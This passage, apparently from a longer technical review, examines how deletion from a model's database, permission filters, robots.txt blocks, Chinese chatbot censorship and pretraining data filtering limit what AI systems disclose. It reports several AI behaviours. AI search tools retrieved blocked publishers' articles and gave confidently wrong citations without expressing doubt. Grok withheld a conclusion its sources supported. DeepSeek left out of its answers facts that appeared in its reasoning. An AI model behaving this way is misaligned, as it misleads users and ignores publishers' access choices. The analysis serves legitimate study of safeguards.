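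The model leaked the answer in 0.11% of the comparisons, or about 14 times. With lookups on, the share of deleted answers that the model still gave depended on the other entries in the database.

| Version of the database | Other entries | Surviving answers | Surviving answers, without the failed databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry per fact | 3.7% | 5% |
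| Alias | The same fact under other names | 6.2% | 9% |
| Collision | Same subject, different answer | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Different wording, same answer | 13.6% | 21% |

The last column is calculated from Raeesi and Roed's detailed results and leaves out three databases (politicians with noise, and the base and alias versions for sports) on which the model scored 1% or less even before any deletion. By the standard in the first section, the questions in those databases are a poor test of a restriction. They make up almost a quarter of the total and lower the averages.

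Results also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the noise version of the countries database, about 35% of the deleted answers came back, compared with about 4% for sports. The country figure is more worrying for an operator because it shows what can happen when the search does find the neighbouring entries.

### How a deleted capital comes back

Raeesi and Roed trace the Washington example from the first section through the audit. They delete the entry

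United States → Capital → Washington, D.C.

Another entry survives because neither its subject nor its relation counts as another name for the deleted ones:

Government of United States → Seat of Government → Washington, D.C.

When asked for the capital, the model looks up "United States, Capital". The entry has been deleted, so the program inserts the value of the closest remaining one, and the model answers "Washington, D.C." If the model doesn't give that answer with lookups off, L is 0 and R is 1.

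In the collision version, the closest surviving entry is

United States → Largest City → New York City

and the model answers "New York City". L and R are both 0 and the deletion counts as a success, although the user now has a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

Raeesi and Roed call a surviving answer a retrieval artifact when no retrieved entry counts as equivalent to the deleted fact. The rate of artifacts matched the average of R almost exactly throughout the audit. They prove that the two must match when L is 0 and the deletion has removed every equivalent entry, so the match confirms that their deletion procedure worked as intended but isn't separate evidence about how the model works.

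The word "artifact" also makes the Washington case sound more mysterious than it is. The procedure deleted only one of the two records that contained the fact, and anyone who knows that a seat of government is usually a capital can infer the answer from the other. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary RAG, where removing records can look like compliance even though the answers still disclose the fact.

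A neighbouring entry can even give the right answer by accident. Suppose the Eastmere assistant were an LMLM, and the council deleted the entry naming Dunmarrow as the builder of the waterworks. A lookup might then return the entry for the swimming pool's builder, which is also Dunmarrow. The assistant would give the correct name although nothing left in the database mentions the waterworks. This may explain why some answers survived even in the base version.

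Raeesi and Roed suggest two remedies. One is to store other names for a fact as pointers to a single record, so that deleting the record removes them all. The other is to delete every entry close enough in meaning to the deleted one, but a cutoff loose enough to catch "Seat of Government" might also catch "Largest City", and the council would lose facts it wanted to keep.

### What happens when a lookup finds nothing

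Much depends on what the program does when no entry resembles the query. Zhao and colleagues claim that an LMLM always looks up facts, so a question about something outside the database fails in a way the operator can detect. Their own tests and the later ones used three different rules for queries with no similar entry.

| Rule when no entry is similar enough | Where researchers used it | Likely result for a deleted fact |
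|---|---|---|
| Insert the word "unknown" | LMLM biography test | The model may repeat "unknown" |
| Let the model continue without a lookup | LMLM test on T-REx; Co-LMLM | The model answers from its weights |
| Insert the closest entry anyway | Deletion audit | The model copies a neighbour's value, right or wrong |

The audit's lookup rule probably raised the number of answers that survived deletion, because every lookup returned an entry, however distant the match. With the rule that inserts "unknown", a deleted fact would come back only if a neighbouring entry passed the similarity threshold.

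A model that continues without a lookup falls back on closed-book answering, which an operator who restricts a system wants to avoid. Feldman and colleagues chose this fallback on purpose, so that Co-LMLM could answer questions about facts missing from the database. It makes an ordinary assistant more helpful, but in a restricted one it means that deleting a fact prompts the model to answer from memory. An operator who wants deletion to restrict the system should choose the rule that inserts "unknown" and log each time it applies. Zhao and colleagues had not trained the model to handle an "unknown", according to the earlier version of the LMLM paper, so its behaviour afterwards is uncertain.

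### Does 0.11% mean the weights are empty?

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the weights contain almost none of the deleted facts. There are several reasons to doubt this, including that the same model scored 38.5% on T-REx without a database.

The two tests use different prompts and scoring. T-REx gives the model a Wikipedia-style sentence to finish and counts the answer as correct if the right word is among the first five. The audit mostly uses questions, which are less suited to a model trained only to continue text, and it requires the whole answer to match. A model that wrote the right name and then kept going would probably pass on T-REx and fail the audit.

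The DEL-OFF condition may also have measured something other than memory. Raeesi and Roed define it as a test in which the model must answer without retrieved evidence. But they describe a leak as a case where retrieval "returns unknown" and the model gives the correct answer anyway. They also raised the probability of the markers that open a lookup, a setting they list for the whole audit. These details suggest that the model still opened a lookup in the DEL-OFF runs and that the program inserted "unknown" as the value.

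If so, the model was trained to copy the inserted value. An answer of "unknown" would then show that the model copies what its lookups return, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model could have produced the fact. The Hollin test, described earlier, has the same flaw.

The detailed scores show that the model didn't just repeat "unknown" every time. In one set of tests, it had to continue sentences about countries with lookups off. In three of the four versions of the country database, its answers contained on average between 13% and 18% of the words in the correct answers, compared with less than 10% in every other combination of database and question form. In those three versions, only about 3–4% of the words it wrote were correct, so its answers must have been much longer than the correct ones. Some of the matches may be common words, such as "Republic". Still, the highest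 figures came from the question form that most resembles T-REx, and an exact-match score would miss nearly all of these partial answers.

The audit also does not compare the LMLM with a standard model of the same size, so it cannot show how much of the near-zero leakage comes from the way the LMLM learned its facts and how much from the strict scoring. A small standard model might also give the exact answer to very few of these questions.

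A stronger audit would block the lookup markers, as Feldman and colleagues did, and put the same questions to a standard model. It would also count any answer containing the deleted name as a leak, and give the model a list of candidate answers. Until someone runs these checks, the 0.11% is good evidence that this LMLM rarely produces a deleted fact when its lookups fail. That may be enough for an operator who controls the whole system, but it wouldn't protect a fact from someone who had a copy of the weights and could switch the lookups off properly.

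### Confining memorized text to part of the weights

Some researchers let the model memorize but try to keep the memorized material in a known place. Zhao and colleagues describe memorization sinks, a 2025 method by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan that isolates memorized content in particular neurons, the network's small computing units, during training. This makes the content easier to remove later. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by the same three researchers on "natively unlearnable" models as an attempt to separate knowledge during pretraining.

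Feldman and colleagues object that memorization sinks still keep the knowledge inside the model. An operator therefore needs access to the weights to make the model forget something, and customers of most commercial models don't have that access. A set of neurons is also harder to inspect than a database entry. The council could search an LMLM's database for "Dunmarrow", but it would have to test a model with memorization sinks by asking it questions.

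### Small models and small databases

Every LMLM in these studies that learned lookups from the start of pretraining is very small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 124 to 382 million parameters, and Feldman and colleagues trained models of 135 and 360 million. Larger models recall facts better, as the first section described, so a large model might memorize a fact that the marking model missed a few times, even if a small one might not. Feldman and colleagues also used at most 90 billion tokens of web text, while SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary model the same size as their larger one, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

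Raeesi and Roed's audit used small databases. The 12 they built have between 100 and 240 facts each, and they tested only 100 facts from the released LMLM. In that test, four of 600 answers (0.7%) survived. They list an audit of the full 54.6 million entries as future work, which suggests that their search covered only part of the database. The full database has 16.2 million different values, so each value appears in more than three entries on average. Most of these repeats are probably harmless, such as thousands of people listed as American, but a larger database also has more entries like "Seat of Government".

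Both studies also covered only simple facts. Zhao and colleagues' database stores only facts that fit an entity, a relation and a value, which leaves out arguments, sequences of events and anything that takes a paragraph to explain. Raeesi and Roed tested only single facts in English, not questions that require the model to combine several. In Eastmere, a reader can infer who built the waterworks by combining the council minutes with the maintenance log, and an LMLM that looked up both facts might make the same inference.

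An LMLM would also need more training before it could work as an assistant. Co-LMLM's database depends on the model's internal state, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the database after further training changes the model. If that training used the ordinary loss, it could also put new facts into the weights.

Zhao and colleagues suggest combining an LMLM with RAG to help with longer or more complicated questions. The operator would then have to clean both the database and the document collection, because a retrieved document that still names Dunmarrow would put the name back into the model's input even after the council had deleted the database entry.

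## Where does filtering sources work in practice?

Filtering sources works best on private documents that nobody has published or used to train a model. It works less well on news articles, which other sites often copy, and on well-known political facts, which most models have already learned. Hazardous technical knowledge is different because a developer can remove it from the training text. In each case, the result depends on whether the restricted material is also in the model's weights or on other pages that the system can reach.

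| Restricted material | In the weights? | On other reachable pages? | What a source filter achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private documents | No, unless someone trained the model on them | Only if another file repeats them | Keeps the text from users without permission |
| News articles | Often, if they predate the knowledge cutoff | Often, as republished copies | Removes the publisher's own pages |
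| Political facts | Usually | Usually | Little, unless something else blocks the answer |
| Hazardous technical knowledge | Yes, unless the developer filtered the training text | Some of it | Blocks text that a filtered model could still use |

### Permission filters in company systems

Companies often connect an assistant to files that only some employees may read. A permission filter checks who is asking and gives the model only the passages that person may see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce such permissions, using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472.

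In metadata filtering, the system stores access rules with each passage and applies them during the search, but a policy change means rewriting the labels on every passage it affects. Namespace separation puts restricted documents in a separate store that ordinary users' searches don't include. This gives strong protection, but the company has to keep duplicate copies and manage a growing number of stores. Post-retrieval filtering searches everything and then drops the forbidden passages before the model reads them. It is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the text has already left the store and only one check keeps it from the model. The example system uses metadata filtering with a second check after the search, and a separate store for the most sensitive class.

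The timing of the filter also affects what the model receives. Filtering during the search replaces forbidden passages with permitted ones, which may be useless, while filtering afterwards may leave the model with no passages. The refusal experiments showed that some models answer wrongly when they receive useless passages but abstain when they receive none.

Dense search, which matches text by similarity of meaning, makes these checks more important. *AGL-1* (2026) warns that it can bring up sensitive text that a user would never see through the company's ordinary software. The paper recommends logging each query with the user's identity, the documents and versions involved, and the reason for allowing or denying access.

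Simple rules enforced by the database seem to work much better than filters that have to judge meaning. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that access rules built into the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% of 1,000 queries, or about two leaks, to zero. But a system with a true leak rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 independent queries. A better reason to trust the rule is that it doesn't depend on how the user words the question. When users left out the project's name, a confidentiality filter in the same survey caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have caught.

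*ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to decide whether a user's role allowed access, and got 85% of the decisions right on a synthetic set of roles. That error rate is too high for a company's files, and the paper states that the system isn't ready to deploy. Rules based on labels need correct labels, though. The survey describes a defence that combined several kinds of search and was still vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

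Permission filtering can work when the model has no other source for the information. Suppose the Eastmere council's lawyer writes a memo estimating what the dispute with Dunmarrow will cost. The memo is unpublished and was written after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the filter keeps it from residents, the assistant can only guess the figure, however a resident words the question. The filter also has to cover any budget paper that sets aside money for "legal matters", because that could give a resident a good estimate.

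This kind of filter has no effect on what happens after an authorised user retrieves the text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once the text is in its input. It describes newer systems that check permissions again just before the text reaches the model. But if a council officer saves a summary of the memo in a shared folder, someone who isn't allowed to read the memo could still read the summary.

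### Models trained on private documents

Fine-tuning a model on private files removes the main advantage of permission filtering. Experiments by Bhushan and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can answer most questions about its training documents without searching. A permission filter then has no passages to screen. If a company trains one model on every department's files, all its employees query the same weights, so they could get answers from files they aren't allowed to read.

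This is only indirect evidence about leaks across permissions, because Bhushan and colleagues measured how much the model memorized and didn't divide users into groups with different rights. A direct test would involve fine-tuning a model on files from several departments, questioning it as a user who may read none of them, and making the comparison with the original model described earlier. Without results from such a test, it's safest to assume that any user of a fine-tuned model can access whatever it learned.

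*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes a mixture of experts, a model made of several specialised parts with a router that chooses between them. A company trains each expert only on documents that one role or clearance level may read, and the router skips the experts that a user has no right to consult. The company must be able to train the model itself, and the design would fail if restricted text adjusted any part of the model that all users share.

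*Permit* (2026) instead enforces permissions as the model generates text, by intervening in its internal representations. This gives finer control than dropping whole documents, but the knowledge stays in the weights and the protection depends on the intervention working every time. For most companies, it is simpler to keep restricted files out of fine-tuning and leave them in a filtered datastore. A limited memory language model would similarly aim to keep individual facts out of its weights.

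### Separate controls for training and search

A news publisher has less control because its articles are public. Its main tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. AI companies use different crawlers, or different names in this file, for different purposes.

| Name in robots.txt | Company | What a block is meant to stop |
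|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collection of pages for training |
| OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Live retrieval for ChatGPT's answers |
| Google-Extended | Google | Use by Gemini, without affecting Google search |
| BingBot | Microsoft | Bing search and the Copilot assistant together |

A publisher that blocks only GPTBot is trying to keep its articles out of the training data for future models while still appearing in ChatGPT's search results. Blocking only the two retrieval crawlers allows training but restricts retrieval, so ChatGPT may state what an article reported without sending any readers to it.

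The controls also don't give publishers all the choices they want. A publisher that blocks BingBot to keep its pages out of Copilot also removes them from Bing. Columbia Journalism Review reports testimony from Google's antitrust hearings that the company can use a publisher's articles in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, even if the publisher has opted out of training.

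Many sites block AI crawlers anyway. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the share of the 1,000 most popular websites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, rose from 5% at its launch in August 2023 to 35.7% a year later. Blocking was much rarer across the wider web. In June 2024, AI crawlers reached about 39% of the top million sites, but only 2.98% of those sites took measures against them, according to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. An earlier Reuters Institute count found that more news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler than Google's AI crawler, and that 97% of those blocking Google's also blocked OpenAI's.

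In commercial search tools, the operator of the assistant sets the lists of allowed and blocked sites. Both kinds of list filter pages by address rather than content, so blocking a newspaper's domain doesn't block a copy of its article on a news portal. An allowed-site list does block the copy, unless the portal is on the list.

### The Tow Center test

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well these controls worked. *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) introduces the results, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the full method. The researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers, some of which allowed AI crawlers and some of which blocked them. They gave each excerpt to eight assistants with live search and asked for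 the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it shouldn't have been able to reach, though the researchers expected assistants to decline when a publisher had blocked their crawlers. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled articles in *National Geographic*, which blocked its crawlers and had no agreement with the company.

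The assistants did badly with permitted articles too. They answered more than 60% of all queries incorrectly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times in 200, showed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined. ChatGPT's search crawler had permission from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a content agreement with OpenAI, but it identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts. Copilot declined more often than any other assistant, although no publisher in the test blocked it. A publisher's decision to block or allow an assistant was therefore a poor guide to how the assistant would respond.

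Blocking a publisher's site doesn't always keep its articles out of an assistant's answers, partly because other sites carry copies. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a version of its article on Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles tested, even though Perplexity had an agreement with the newspaper. An assistant may also find a quotation from a blocked article on another site.

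The test couldn't show how a system got its answer. The researchers suspected that Perplexity had ignored *National Geographic*'s settings, and noted that a developer and *Wired* had reported such behaviour before, but they accepted that there were other possible explanations. Some older articles might have been in the model's weights, for example. A closed-book run would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers ran each query only once and warned that a second run would probably give different answers. They also couldn't check whether publishers used blocking tools other than robots.txt.

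Later figures from a different kind of study point the same way. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* used data from a commercial tool that tracks which pages AI assistants cite. About 75% of the sites that blocked OpenAI's or Google's AI crawlers still appeared in citations, and about 70% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that blocked its live-retrieval crawlers. The second figure depends heavily on how many sites in the sample block those crawlers, so it doesn't measure how much blocking reduces citations. BuzzStream also sells marketing software and isn't neutral. Still, these results would be unlikely if a block in robots.txt reliably kept a publisher out of AI answers.

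### The instruction that Grok should ignore some sources

Political filtering usually concerns material that is both in the model's weights and widely available on the web. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok was to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change, blamed an employee who hadn't asked for approval, and said the company reversed it after users pointed it out.

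Elektroniktidningen's *Så förklarade Grok sin censur av anklagelsen mot Elon Musk*, a Swedish article, prints a conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and to reflect on its instructions. The search results were still in the input, and most of them pointed to Musk. Grok's written reasoning began with a draft that named him. It then turned to the instruction to ignore those sources, described the conflict as a paradox, and settled on a reply that it couldn't give a definitive name.

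Grok could still see the pages, so this was an instruction rather than a filter. Even if the pages had been removed, the claim would probably still have been in the model's weights. According to the article, Grok's habit of naming Musk had made international news the previous November. The system prompt also forbade Grok to state anything the sources didn't support, which may be why it named nobody after setting those sources aside. One conversation isn't enough to settle this, and the user's request to reflect on the instructions may have made Grok pay more attention to them.

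Grok's answers changed again after the reversal. On 13 April, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 now called the question inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it. The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of a deliberate change. From outside, a new instruction, further training or an output filter could each produce the same answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that xAI told Grok in July to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That instruction leaves the sources in place and changes how much weight the model gives them.

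### Search filters and trained refusals in Chinese chatbots

Chinese law requires chatbot operators to restrict political content, so their chatbots are useful for studying where in a system such restrictions are applied. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) distinguishes "hard" censorship on search platforms, where a sensitive query returns nothing, from "soft" censorship, where it returns results only from authorised sources, much like an allowed-site list.

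Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied five chatbots with search switched on. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts, translated them into English and two forms of written Chinese, and asked each of the 240 versions five times in March 2025. They compared what each service displayed with the signals its server sent to tell blocks by the service from refusals written by the model. They also worked out whether each block came when the user sent the question, around the search, or while the model was answering.

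| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common point of blocking | Share of blocks around the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer (78.6%) | 21.2% |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer (about 53%) | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62.2%) | A few |
| Qwen | 62 | Question (74%) | None |
| Doubao | 14 | Question (88.7%) | None |

None of the five relied mainly on controlling the search. In three of them, most blocks came after the model had started to write an answer, so neither its training nor its search results had kept the sensitive material out. The searches weren't limited to authorised sources either. Seven of the 33 most frequent domains in the search results, including those of Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China.

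Some services blocked more answers when they searched. Excluding questions it blocked at the start, DeepSeek answered 22.4% of the time after completing a search and 88.3% when it skipped the search. Retrieved pages may bring sensitive names into an answer and set off the filter. But DeepSeek chose when to search and did so only about 15% of the time, so it may have searched on the most sensitive questions. Qwen answered slightly more often after searching.

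Ablove and colleagues excluded trained refusals from their study, but other work covers them. *R1dacted* (2025) looked for questions that DeepSeek's R1 model refuses and comparable models answer. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), *R1dacted* traced this censorship to the model's weights and not only to DeepSeek's online service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and found facts in the reasoning that the answers left out. Such a model would withhold information even with a perfect search tool, so the removal of documents would not explain what it withholds.

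A test on company reports distinguishes more directly between refusals by the model and refusals by the service. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, and no other model refused any. The usual trigger was the name of a Chinese leader in the retrieved text. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's own service but answered identical requests sent by another route, so those refusals came from the service, not the weights. Adding an ordinary document to a RAG system can therefore make the assistant stop answering.

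These studies show where blocks and refusals occur, but they don't measure the effect of filtering search results by itself. Measuring that would take the three-run comparison from the first section, using an open-weight model outside any company's service. In the restricted run, the model would be able to search only authorised sources.

Control over sources can also affect a model during training. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) describes how China's block on Wikipedia strengthened Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia that researchers increasingly used to train Chinese language models. UC San Diego reports a newer study that compared two sources of Chinese state-coordinated media with a large public training dataset. More than 3.1 million documents, about 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion, had substantial overlap in phrasing with the state media. The share reached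 23% among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material, because it also appears elsewhere, as a blocked newspaper's articles do on Yahoo News.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* on biology knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. They measured this knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to track related knowledge.

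O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. To filter the text, a program checked each document against a list of keywords and sent any with two or more matches to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more matches, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. The version with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

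A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest option, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology.

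The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of the alternatives. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models trained normally and then treated to suppress the knowledge. One of those treatments, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing goes wrong on a chosen subject. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

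O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with the missing information in the input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. Although the filtered models hadn't learned the facts in training, they performed well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract. None of the defences held up under every kind of test, and the researchers recommend using several together.

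These are small models, and the benchmark tests factual knowledge, not whether a person could carry out anything dangerous. Later work suggests that the effect doesn't fade with size, at least over a modest range. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. It adds that developers of biological models already filter their training data (Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes), but that no one had tested how durable this safeguard is in such models.

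In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a subject out of the pretraining data and also trained models to get worse at it during pretraining. In their test on medicine, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model with filtering alone before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. A stronger setting made the knowledge harder to regain but also harmed performance on the text the model was meant to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

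Filters also remove useful text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined pretraining filters and asked people which sentences they would keep. They chose to keep 76 as practical advice, including one on how doctors examine warts. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government could use these methods to suppress information, and that altering public data would affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

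### Combining the two kinds of filter

A model trained on filtered text can't recall the missing facts, but it will use them if a search tool supplies them. Filtering the search results prevents this, but doesn't stop a model from recalling facts it learned in training. With both filters in place, the model can't get the answer directly from memory or search, although it may still be able to infer it from permitted documents.

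*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt to divide material between the weights and a datastore, in this case to reduce copyright risk. The model was trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and it retrieved riskier text from a datastore when answering. Copyright owners could have their text removed from the datastore without any retraining. Without the datastore, the model did well on subjects that its training text covered and fell short on others. Adding the datastore greatly narrowed the gap with Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and sometimes closed it. Deletion could work because the removed text had never been in the weights, unlike the memorized books described earlier.

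O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hazardous knowledge in models that a company runs on its own servers. The company would filter the training text, keep the removed knowledge in a database, and let the model search it only for trusted users. A permission rule could then protect a hazardous fact much as it protects a private document, because the weights would not also contain it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead proposes two models, a filtered one for the public and one for trusted users that also has the removed knowledge. A developer could make the second with fairly little compute by training the filtered model further on the missing text.

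*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead leaves the knowledge in the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse hazardous questions unless its reply opens with a special marker, which the company's server writes. The paper accepts the risk that someone might get around this condition. With a filtered model and a separate database, a failed permission check exposes only the passages the search returns, but if the marker system failed, the model could draw on everything it had learned about the subject.

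The combined approach is weakest on the open web. A database can check the labels on private files, but public pages are not labelled as containing hazardous biology, so a filter has to classify them by their content. The survey of RAG protection found this less reliable than using labels. O'Brien and colleagues add that when the information is easy to find online, a model probably gives little extra help, because a person could run the same search.

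Data filtering is also available only to a model's developer. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering their training text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. An operator who rents such a model can't assume that its weights lack knowledge of a subject, and has to test the model closed-book.
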